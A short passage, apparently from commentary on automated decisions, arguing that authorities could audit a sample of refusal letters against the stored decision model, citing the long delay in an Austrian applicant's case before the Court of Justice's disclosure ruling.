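Authorities could depend less on complaints by checking a sample of refusal letters against the stored model. They would need experts to do this, but applicants would not have to become experts themselves. It might also be quicker than going to court, since more than five years passed between the Austrian decision in CK's favour and the Court of Justice's ruling on what the company had to tell her.
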